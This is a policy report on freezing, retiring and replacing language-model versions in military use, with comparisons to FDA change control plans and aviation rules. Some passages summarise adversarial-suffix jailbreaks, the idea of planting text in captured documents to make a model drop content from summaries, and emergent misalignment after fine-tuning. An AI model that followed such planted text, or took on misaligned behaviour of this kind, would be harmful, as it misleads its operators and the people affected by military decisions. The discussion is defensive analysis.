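Other assurances about hosted models are hard to verify. Anthropic says it does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time. That may well be true, but a customer who sees only the answers cannot easily tell a serving-time filter from a limit built in during training. Logging the complete prompt would not solve this, because the customer's log does not record what happens on the supplier's servers.

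Most of the military's million-plus users are closer to this second situation. They use language models through GenAI.mil, where Google does not provide them with dedicated data centers. Published accounts do not say whether Google, OpenAI or xAI can change a model there without the department's approval. The litigation cannot settle this, because Claude was never available on the portal.

Third-party hosting reduces the supplier's control to a degree that depends on the arrangement. Customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud, for example, were largely unaffected by the misdirected requests of 2025. A buyer who wants the protection Ramasamy described needs a contract that specifies who holds the weights, who can replace them and who can change the software that runs them.

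## What it costs to keep one model version in service

A department that distrusts a supplier's next version can keep the one it has already approved. Commercial suppliers usually allow this for only one to two and a half years after a version's launch, and sometimes for much less. An army with its own copy of the weights can run the model for as long as it has suitable computers. But the copy doesn't improve, so the disadvantages of keeping it grow as better models appear and attackers learn more about it.

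### Three ways to hold a version fixed

The simplest way to pin a version is to put its dated name in every request to the supplier's service. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" referred to one set of weights until November 30, 2026. Suppliers also offer names that they intend to reassign to different models. Google assigned "gemini-flash-latest" to one model in January 2026 and to another in May. Even a dated name fixes little besides the weights, and it would not have protected against the faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025.

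A copy of a model on an isolated government network, such as the Pentagon's copy of Claude Gov, is harder to change because the supplier cannot reach it. The companies that host the model can still patch the software that runs it. Microsoft promises that security patches to the serving software in Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies, "don't affect outputs". That promise is hard to keep, because even a patch that only changes the order in which numbers are added can change an answer. An agency could check it by comparing the model's answers to the same prompts before and after a patch, but only if the server was deterministic.

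An army can also download open weights, which a developer publishes for others to use, and run them on its own servers. It then controls every layer of the system and can switch on batch-invariant calculation, which slows the model somewhat. It also has to do all the configuration control itself. An engineer who updates the serving software changes the system, even though the weights still match their hash.

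| Layer | Dated version on a supplier's service | Copy on an isolated government network | Downloaded weights on the army's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed until the supplier retires the version | Fixed until the department accepts a new one | Fixed until the army replaces them |
| Number format and serving software | The supplier can change them | The host can change them | The army decides |
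| Chips | The supplier can change them | The host can change them | The army decides, while spares last |
| System prompt, documents and tools | Mostly up to the customer | Up to the department and its contractors | The army decides |
| Safety filters | The supplier can change them | Up to the department and its host | The army decides |

A supplier can withdraw a setting that the customer's tests depend on. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier versions accept only the default temperature for Anthropic's newer models. Google declared the same setting obsolete in July. A tester who certified an old Claude model at temperature 0 therefore cannot repeat the tests on its successor under the same conditions. With downloaded weights, the serving software controls the temperature, so the supplier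 cannot withdraw the setting.

### How long suppliers keep a version running

The table compares retirement terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's dates are from June 2026 and the others are from the autumn. Amazon's terms are for Bedrock, a service that rents out many companies' models and also runs in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for US government customers. They come from AWS's *Model lifecycle*, for models launched since September 7, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, for earlier ones.

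| Service | Notice before a version ends | Example | Time from launch to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 | 16 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| Google's Gemini API | 14 days in this example | Gemini 4 Argon | 2 months |
| Azure Government | Date set at launch, with reminders 60 and 30 days before | GPT-5.1 | 18 months |
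| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days for new models, at least 6 months for older ones | Claude 3 Haiku in GovCloud | 30 months |

These terms don't reliably predict what happens to a particular model. OpenAI announced on October 14 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, giving three months' notice instead of six. Amazon promises at least six months for older models, but its list gives Claude 3 Haiku 34 days in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore. Some models last longer than promised. Microsoft normally retires a model in Azure Government 18 months after its commercial launch, but its schedule keeps GPT-4.1 there for 30 months, until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI stops offering it.

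Google's terms have become harder to plan around. In 2025, Google usually gave a stable Gemini model on its cloud platform a retirement date one year after release, so customers knew the date from the start. By May 2026, Google was announcing the date only after the next stable version came out. Customers of the separate Gemini API had even less certainty, because Google told them on September 18 that it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records the notice for two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, on November 2. It is not clear from published accounts which terms apply to Gemini on GenAI.mil.

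Suppliers also differ in how they handle requests for retired versions. Anthropic and Amazon return an error, while Google often answers with a newer model. From December 15, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which may spend longer reasoning about hard tasks. Google announced the switch, so it isn't strictly a silent change, but if operators missed the announcement, their program will keep working with no sign that the model is different. In Azure Government, Microsoft also automatically upgrades customers without reserved capacity if the replacement is available in the same region.

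If a model fails during an operation, the unit using it might prefer a substitute to an error message, but a certifier should prefer the error because somebody will notice it. The army can meet both needs if it chooses the substitute itself, tests it in advance and has its own software make the switch.

Under Amazon's terms, once Bedrock has scheduled a model for retirement, an existing customer who does not use it for 15 days may lose access. A tool that military planners open only for exercises or crises could therefore stop working months before the official retirement date. Sending a few test prompts every day would probably prevent this, and the customer should be doing that anyway to detect changes.

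Preview versions are the least suitable for freezing. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a commercial user asks when Google will shut down a preview model on its enterprise platform. The user says the model is the core of a decision system, so even minor changes in its answers are a serious risk. The enterprise platform sets its own shutdown dates, but on the Gemini API, Google shut the same preview down 18 days after releasing the finished version. Azure Government avoids this problem by not offering previews.

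Security approval takes up much of the time a model version is available. Claude 3 Haiku was released in March 2024 but was not approved for Defense Department data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 until May 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025). Amazon withdrew it from GovCloud on September 10, 2026, so the department's users had less than 16 months of approved use from a model that was on sale for 30. In Azure Government, the 18 months start at commercial launch. If approval took two years, the longest delay Cameron Stanley described, it would arrive six months after the model was withdrawn.

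Azure Government customers can test a replacement model there for about 30 days before Microsoft retires the old one. They can start testing on Microsoft's commercial cloud about 90 days before the retirement, but only with prompts they are allowed to send outside the government cloud.

Weapons stay in service far longer than any of these models. The Patriot was still in service in 2026, 35 years after the failure at Dhahran. If a language model had been installed in a Patriot battery in 1991 and each version had lasted 18 months, it would have needed replacing 23 times by then. The Army has changed the Patriot's own software many times, including six times during the Gulf War, so nobody should expect a model to stay the same for 35 years. But the Army chose when to make those changes, whereas a customer of these services has to change when the supplier does.

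Some customers can pay to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity, and Amazon allows private arrangements with the model's developer. For older models on Bedrock, the developer can also raise the price during the last months of service. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make them available again at some point, but it doesn't guarantee access. A weapons program therefore needs a contractual right to continued service before it certifies anything.

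The customer also needs a permanent place to keep its tests. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools, so customers who kept their regression tests there have had to move them.

### What a frozen model doesn't learn

The largest loss from keeping one model version is usually capability. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. According to Anthropic's launch announcements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent of them in October 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9 percent in November 2025. A team still using Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that point would have gone without the improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model too, and Anthropic will retire it in January 2027.

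OpenAI's recommended replacements give a rough idea of the change since then. It recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were once its main models, and to users of GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 family. OpenAI has a commercial interest in moving customers to new models, but it would be unlikely to recommend one of its smaller models to users of its former main models if many of those users would find the answers worse.

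How much a military user loses by keeping an older model version depends on the task. A model that already copies grid references almost perfectly has little room to improve, and its test record is worth keeping, but one that writes software or finds connections in thousands of intelligence reports may fall far behind newer versions within a year. A newer version can also be better on average but worse at particular tasks. When GPT-4 changed in 2023, some users' programs stopped working.

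A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, but if Microsoft keeps to its schedule, agencies will still be able to use the model in October 2027. That data doesn't include the 2026 war with Iran or the fact that the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.

Operators can supply recent facts by adding retrieved documents to the prompt. This works well when the user asks about something the documents cover, but less well when the model's old knowledge affects an answer without anyone noticing, such as when an answer treats an enemy unit's 2024 equipment as current. The document collection also has to change every day, even though the system is called "frozen". A certifier cannot approve each new document, so the approval has to cover the process for adding documents.

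### Attacks, spare parts and shared faults

Attackers can keep finding new ways to exploit a model version for as long as it stays in service unchanged. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for strings of odd characters which, when added to a request, make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Zou and colleagues ran the search on downloadable models, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial models. An enemy could search in the same way for text that makes a model leave something out of a summary, then plant that text in a document it expects the other side to capture.

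A developer that learns of an attack using particular strings of text can train the next version to resist it, but the frozen version stays vulnerable. Its operators can put a filter in front of the model to block the known strings. The filter changes the system around the model, so it needs its own tests, and it won't block strings that nobody has reported yet. An isolated network protects the servers from intruders, but it doesn't help if the harmful text arrives inside an ordinary intelligence report.

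The serving software has ordinary security flaws. In April 2025, the developers of vLLM disclosed that a flaw in an optional component let an attacker run commands on the server, and they fixed it in version 0.8.5. An operator who had frozen an earlier version with that component enabled had to either leave the flaw in place or change the configuration. Installing the fix is usually the better choice. An operator can keep the same weights for years, but it is dangerous to freeze the rest of the system on any network that an attacker might reach.

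If an army runs its model on 800 GPUs and 5 percent of them fail each year, it will need about 400 spares over ten years, probably for a chip that the manufacturer stopped making early in that period. It could move the weights to newer chips, but a new type of GPU changes the text of many answers, so an army that had certified particular answers would have to repeat the certification. If it kept the old chips, it would also need engineers who understood software that the rest of the industry had abandoned.

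All units that use the same model version share its faults, as the Patriot batteries did. If two advisers each get 1 percent of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1 question in 10,000. If they are copies of one model, running at temperature 0 on the same kind of server and given the same question, both will be wrong on 1 question in 100. A headquarters that asks another headquarters using the same version to check a wrong answer gets the same mistake back and may take it as confirmation.

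Using several versions makes a shared failure less likely, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. But if each version needs 6 million test runs, three versions need 18 million. They also need three sets of spare parts, and operators have to learn three lists of weaknesses.

Users can also work around a fault they know about. Operators who know that a model misreads dates in one format can check those dates. An upgrade may remove that fault, but the operators will not know what faults the new version has. This is the best reason to keep an old version in a job it already does well enough, but it only holds if somebody records the faults and tells every unit about them.

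### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon's systems

The removal of Claude in 2026 is the best public example of what it takes to replace a model built into other software. The department allowed itself up to 180 days from early March, so the work should have ended by around August 30.

Loading a different model was the easiest part of replacing Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. The replacement needed its own security reviews before it could be used on a classified system, and engineers had to disconnect Claude from one piece of software at a time. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

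Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the company's products "are integrated with Anthropic" and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). A prompt that gets a neat table from Claude may get three paragraphs from another model, so to switch models, engineers have to run each workflow in Palantir's Maven with the new one, rewrite the prompts that fail and test the result. The rewritten prompts then become part of a new baseline.

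Kahn expected a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, in the early stages of the switch. Users knew Claude's faults but not its replacement's. The most skilled users had the most to lose, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best. A list of the new model's known errors would have helped them, but somebody would first have had to test the model on their tasks.

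The published dates suggest that the last part of the removal was the slowest.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| Early March | The department orders the removal |
| June 8 | Tests of possible replacements under way |
| July | An Air Force laboratory gives its contractors until September 1 |
| August 26 | A report puts the removal at 90 percent |
| September 10 | Emil Michael puts it at about 90 percent and says that Maven moved "months ago" |
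| October 5 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The August figure comes from the Russian news site BFM.ru, which applied it to Anthropic's products. Two weeks later, Michael gave Vincent and other reporters the same figure, but for classified work. The two figures may measure different things, or the remaining tenth may have been hard to move. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The removal took about seven months and ended roughly five weeks late, even though the defense secretary had ordered it and the department had publicly called Anthropic a security risk.

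The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products as well as remove them, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews, which credits Breaking Defense. An organization with complete configuration records would already know where the model was. Without such records, nobody can be sure what total the 90 percent is based on.

According to an October report from BBC News Mundo, the removal is now complete, at least for the department's own use, and the September court ruling left the ban in place. None of these accounts compares how often Maven's users got wrong answers before and after the change, so readers cannot tell whether the replacement was careless or just fast.

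A planned replacement should go better than this. Engineers could run the old and new models side by side for months and rewrite the prompts before anyone depended on the new ones. They could also keep prompts in a separate, well-documented file instead of scattering them through the software. These steps cost money even in years when no model is replaced, so they are easy to postpone.

### Armies that download their models

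An army that had downloaded its model would not have faced this deadline, because a developer cannot withdraw a file the army already has. American agencies can now rent downloadable models as well. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced in April that GovCloud would offer such models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Amazon can also retire these models. In its commercial regions, it will stop hosting several Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 in March 2027. But a customer can then keep using the same model by loading its weights on another server, which is impossible with GPT-5 or Gemini.

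Researchers linked to the Chinese military have used American weights in this way. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body, had built a tool called ChatBIT on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's license prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that the use was unauthorized, but it had no way to stop it. Reuters' evidence was a research paper, which does not show that any unit used ChatBIT in the field.

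By 2025 the Chinese military had turned mainly to Chinese models. In October of that year, Reuters reported seeing a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Tenders and trade displays show what an army wants to buy or a company wants to sell, but they are weak evidence that the systems work.

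The weights of a downloaded model stay the same unless someone changes the file, and an engineer can verify this with a hash. But the army also gets no automatic repairs. When a developer improves an open model, it publishes new weights, which the army has to find, download and test like any other new version. Meta has no obligation to help a Chinese military laboratory with Llama 2 and has strong reasons not to. DeepSeek may well be willing to help the Chinese military, so support depends on who the user is as well as on how it got the weights.

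Publishing the weights also helps attackers. An enemy who knows which open model an army uses can download the same file and search for harmful strings without sending any requests to the army's system. Fine-tuning the army's copy may stop some of those strings from working, but an army should not count on that, because strings in Zou's experiments worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen.

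Fine-tuning a tested model also produces an untested version. ChatBIT had different weights from Llama 2, so nobody could assume that test results for Llama 2 still applied to it. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior outside the subject of the new training, as Gao and colleagues' experiment with a small Llama model showed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the new version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. They saw a similar, weaker effect in downloadable models.

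Betley's training data was harmful, and a file of ordinary military dialogues would probably have a milder effect. But the laboratory that does the fine-tuning has to check this itself, because the developer never tested the fine-tuned model. Each later round of training creates another version that needs the same testing. An army that wants to add knowledge without giving up its test results can supply the model with retrieved documents instead of changing its weights, though it still has to test how the model uses them.

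The following points about stolen weights are inferences, not based on a known case. A stolen file would stay fixed, as a downloaded one does, and the developer could neither patch it nor switch it off. The thief would probably be worse off than someone who downloaded an open model, because developers publish open weights with instructions, recommended settings and software that runs them. A thief might have to reconstruct these, and a wrong setting could make the answers worse without making them obviously wrong. The thief would also lack the developer's unpublished test results, unless those were stolen too.

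A thief would also have trouble confirming that the file was genuine. Someone who downloads an open model can compare its hash with the one the developer publishes, but a thief has no trustworthy hash to compare with. A developer that noticed the theft in time could have let the thief take an altered copy. The owner would also still have the original and could search it for inputs that make the thief's copy fail.

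## Approving changes before they are made: the US rule for medical devices

A buyer who doesn't want to keep an aging model can try to get its replacement approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers do this through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and the tests each must pass. If FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. This suits a company that trains its own model. An army that buys a general-purpose language model could set similar tests, but it could not describe the changes in advance.

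### What FDA agrees to in advance

In December 2022, Congress created the legal basis for approving device changes in advance by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A change consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. The device must already be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product approved by promising a better version. FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and make the manufacturer notify people if the device does not work as intended.

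FDA explains what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition is the August 2025 reissue. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data to reduce false alarms.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand.
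- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can have it seized.

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan covers retraining the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies. If a retrained version can also predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no test for it.

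If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not install the update. It may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This prevents the manufacturer from retesting a bad update until it passes by chance. If a bad update had a 5 percent chance of passing each test, it would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tests.

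### An update to a lung-scan program

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

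Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. The program combines the two models' results. If the breathing measurement is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program does not flag.

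| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity less than 10 points below version 1's | – | 3.6 points higher (from 1.2 lower to 9.1 higher) |
| Specificity less than 10 points below version 1's | – | 1.4 points higher (from 0.5 lower to 3.7 higher) |

The ranges in brackets show how much the difference might vary by chance. The researchers estimated them by drawing 3,000 random samples from the 300 patients and recalculating the difference each time. Version 2 passed because even the unfavorable end of each range was well within 10 points. Both ranges include zero, so the results do not prove that version 2 is better than version 1.

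The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. The published totals imply that eight of those results went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. This kind of plan allows new errors if the overall figures hold up, which is reasonable for a program that supports a doctor's diagnosis. Someone approving a model that checks a no-strike list would want to examine the two new errors before accepting the update.

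Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the test becomes less useful if IMVARIA keeps reusing those patients for later versions. A developer that tries many updates on one set of patients and keeps the best may choose one that just happens to suit that set.

FDA's hypothetical examples indicate that Fibresolve would need a new application to detect a different lung disease, even with equally good test results. In one example, software that checks feeding tubes needs a new application when it also starts looking for collapsed lungs. The examples also indicate that Fibresolve would need a new application to give results directly to patients. IMVARIA would probably also have to apply again if it made a planned change but judged the results against a different reference diagnosis from the one in its protocol.

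### Writing such a plan for a language model

Suppose an army wants a plan for a commercial language model that checks whether a building is on a no-strike list.

| Part of the plan | IMVARIA | The army |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Can name the new inputs and the added model | Can write only that the supplier will replace the weights |
| Training data and methods | Controls both | Controls neither and may not know what they are |
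| Tests and pass marks | Can set them in advance | Can set them in advance |
| Impact assessment | Can assess each named change | Can assess the harm a wrong answer would do, but not which answers will change |
| If the new version fails | Keeps the old one | Keeps the old one only while it can still run it |

A plan can cover replacing the whole model. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes one for SleepStageML, which identifies stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity. Its maker, Beacon Biosignals, may modify several parts of the program, including the machine learning model. But SleepStageML performs only one task, so a good test of that task covers most of what a new model could get wrong, and Beacon also controls the training.

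The army could make its problem more like Beacon's by approving the model for a single task instead of for general use. Its software could send the model a building's details in a fixed format and accept only three answers: "on the list", "not on the list" and "ask an officer". Testers could then measure how often each new version gave a wrong answer, though this would take thousands of runs per scenario. If users could also type questions freely, testers would learn little from those runs about the model's other answers.

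The army could not copy IMVARIA's pass marks. If the old model were wrong in 1 case in 1,000, a margin of 10 percentage points would allow a successor that was wrong in about 100. The army would need a much tighter limit on missed no-strike buildings and a separate, looser limit on unnecessary referrals to an officer.

New abilities would also be harder to control than in FDA's intensive-care example. A device manufacturer decides what to advertise, but soldiers will discover what a new language model can do and use those abilities even if no one has approved them. The fixed format would help here too, because soldiers could not ask the model for anything else.

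*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt the American method, points out that pre-approved change plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. An acceptance test partly avoids this problem because testers can run it without knowing what the supplier changed. But they still have to foresee the faults, and OpenAI failed to do that with GPT-4o.

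The army's plan would therefore consist mostly of acceptance tests, limits on use and a fallback. Fibresolve's fallback is a useful example, because version 1 stays installed and takes over when version 2 lacks the data it needs. An army could likewise keep the last approved model ready while it tests the next one, if it still has access to the older model.

### What FDA and its advisers have said about generative AI

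FDA has no special policy yet for devices that use generative AI. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records what FDA's outside advisers recommended for these devices in November 2024. They wanted manufacturers to measure how repeatable a device's results are before selling it, and thought users might need to know that its answers may not be reproducible. They recognized that manufacturers could find this evidence difficult to supply for a device built on another company's model. They also called change control plans a useful framework for monitoring devices in service.

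In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper states that it is not guidance and does not propose a change of policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, describes it in detail. FDA would test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, instead of the language model alone. The tests would include repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the tests and compare the results with the original ones, possibly under a change control plan.

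FDA also asks what should happen when a model's developer, rather than the device manufacturer, changes the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorization before the change. Prior authorization would be hard to apply to a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the change might reach patients before the manufacturer knew about it. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch such a change. A nightly test would catch a large change in quality but could easily miss a fault as rare as Anthropic's was at first.

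Under one proposal, a model's developer could voluntarily file confidential details with FDA that the device manufacturer may not have, including the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorize the model for any use, and manufacturers would still have to show that their devices were safe. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details. The Pentagon could offer a stronger incentive by requiring a similar file in its contracts.

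FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more skeptical and writes that FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice. Lenz also objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should derive pass marks for devices whose outputs vary. For an army, that gap matters more than the exact form of the plan, because its plan would depend almost entirely on the pass marks. Monitoring would also be harder in war, because an army may never find out who was in a building it destroyed, whereas a hospital often learns later whether a diagnosis was right.

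At least one device that uses a language model has received clearance: UpDoc, which helps patients manage their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that its maker describes it as the first cleared device of its type with a patient-facing language model. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that the model talks to the patient and records readings, while a separate program calculates doses from a doctor's instructions. A new language model therefore cannot change the dosing rules, but it could still record a blood sugar reading of 210 as 120, and the other program would then calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

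### Defense software, British policy and aircraft

The closest American military practice is continuous authorization to operate, which the Pentagon set out in a February 2022 memorandum. Under an ordinary authorization, an official accepts the security risks of a system, usually for up to three years. Under a continuous one, the official approves how a team builds, checks and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions without a separate decision each time, as long as it keeps meeting the conditions. This could shorten the approvals that have delayed new models, but like them it covers security, not the quality of a model's answers.

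JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers more of the problem. It requires teams to manage safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major defense organization has a senior officer responsible for this. The directive does not generally ban a model from learning or being replaced while in service. It leaves teams to show that a changed system is still acceptable, but has no equivalent of the FDA's list of changes agreed in advance.

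Aviation regulators are stricter about models that keep learning after approval. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. It covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterward. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, took the same approach in drafts of a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A manufacturer can still replace a frozen model, but the new one counts as a change to the aircraft's design. Approved companies can sign off on minor changes themselves, while major ones generally need the regulator's approval.

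| Rule | Can the model keep learning after approval? | Can a new model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's change control plan | Yes, if the plan allows it and sets limits | Yes, if the plan covers it and it passes the tests |
| Pentagon's continuous authorization | Not specifically addressed | Yes, after security checks |
| JSP 936 | Not generally banned | Yes, if the team shows it is still acceptable |
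| EASA's guidance and the SAE/EUROCAE drafts | Outside their scope | Yes, as a design change |

EASA also expects engineers to define the conditions in which a model may operate. For a camera system that recognizes runways, these might include the weather, the light and the angle of approach. Testers can then sample from the whole range of conditions. An army could similarly list the types of building, location and record that a model may receive in a no-strike check with a fixed format, but it could not do this for an open chat window.
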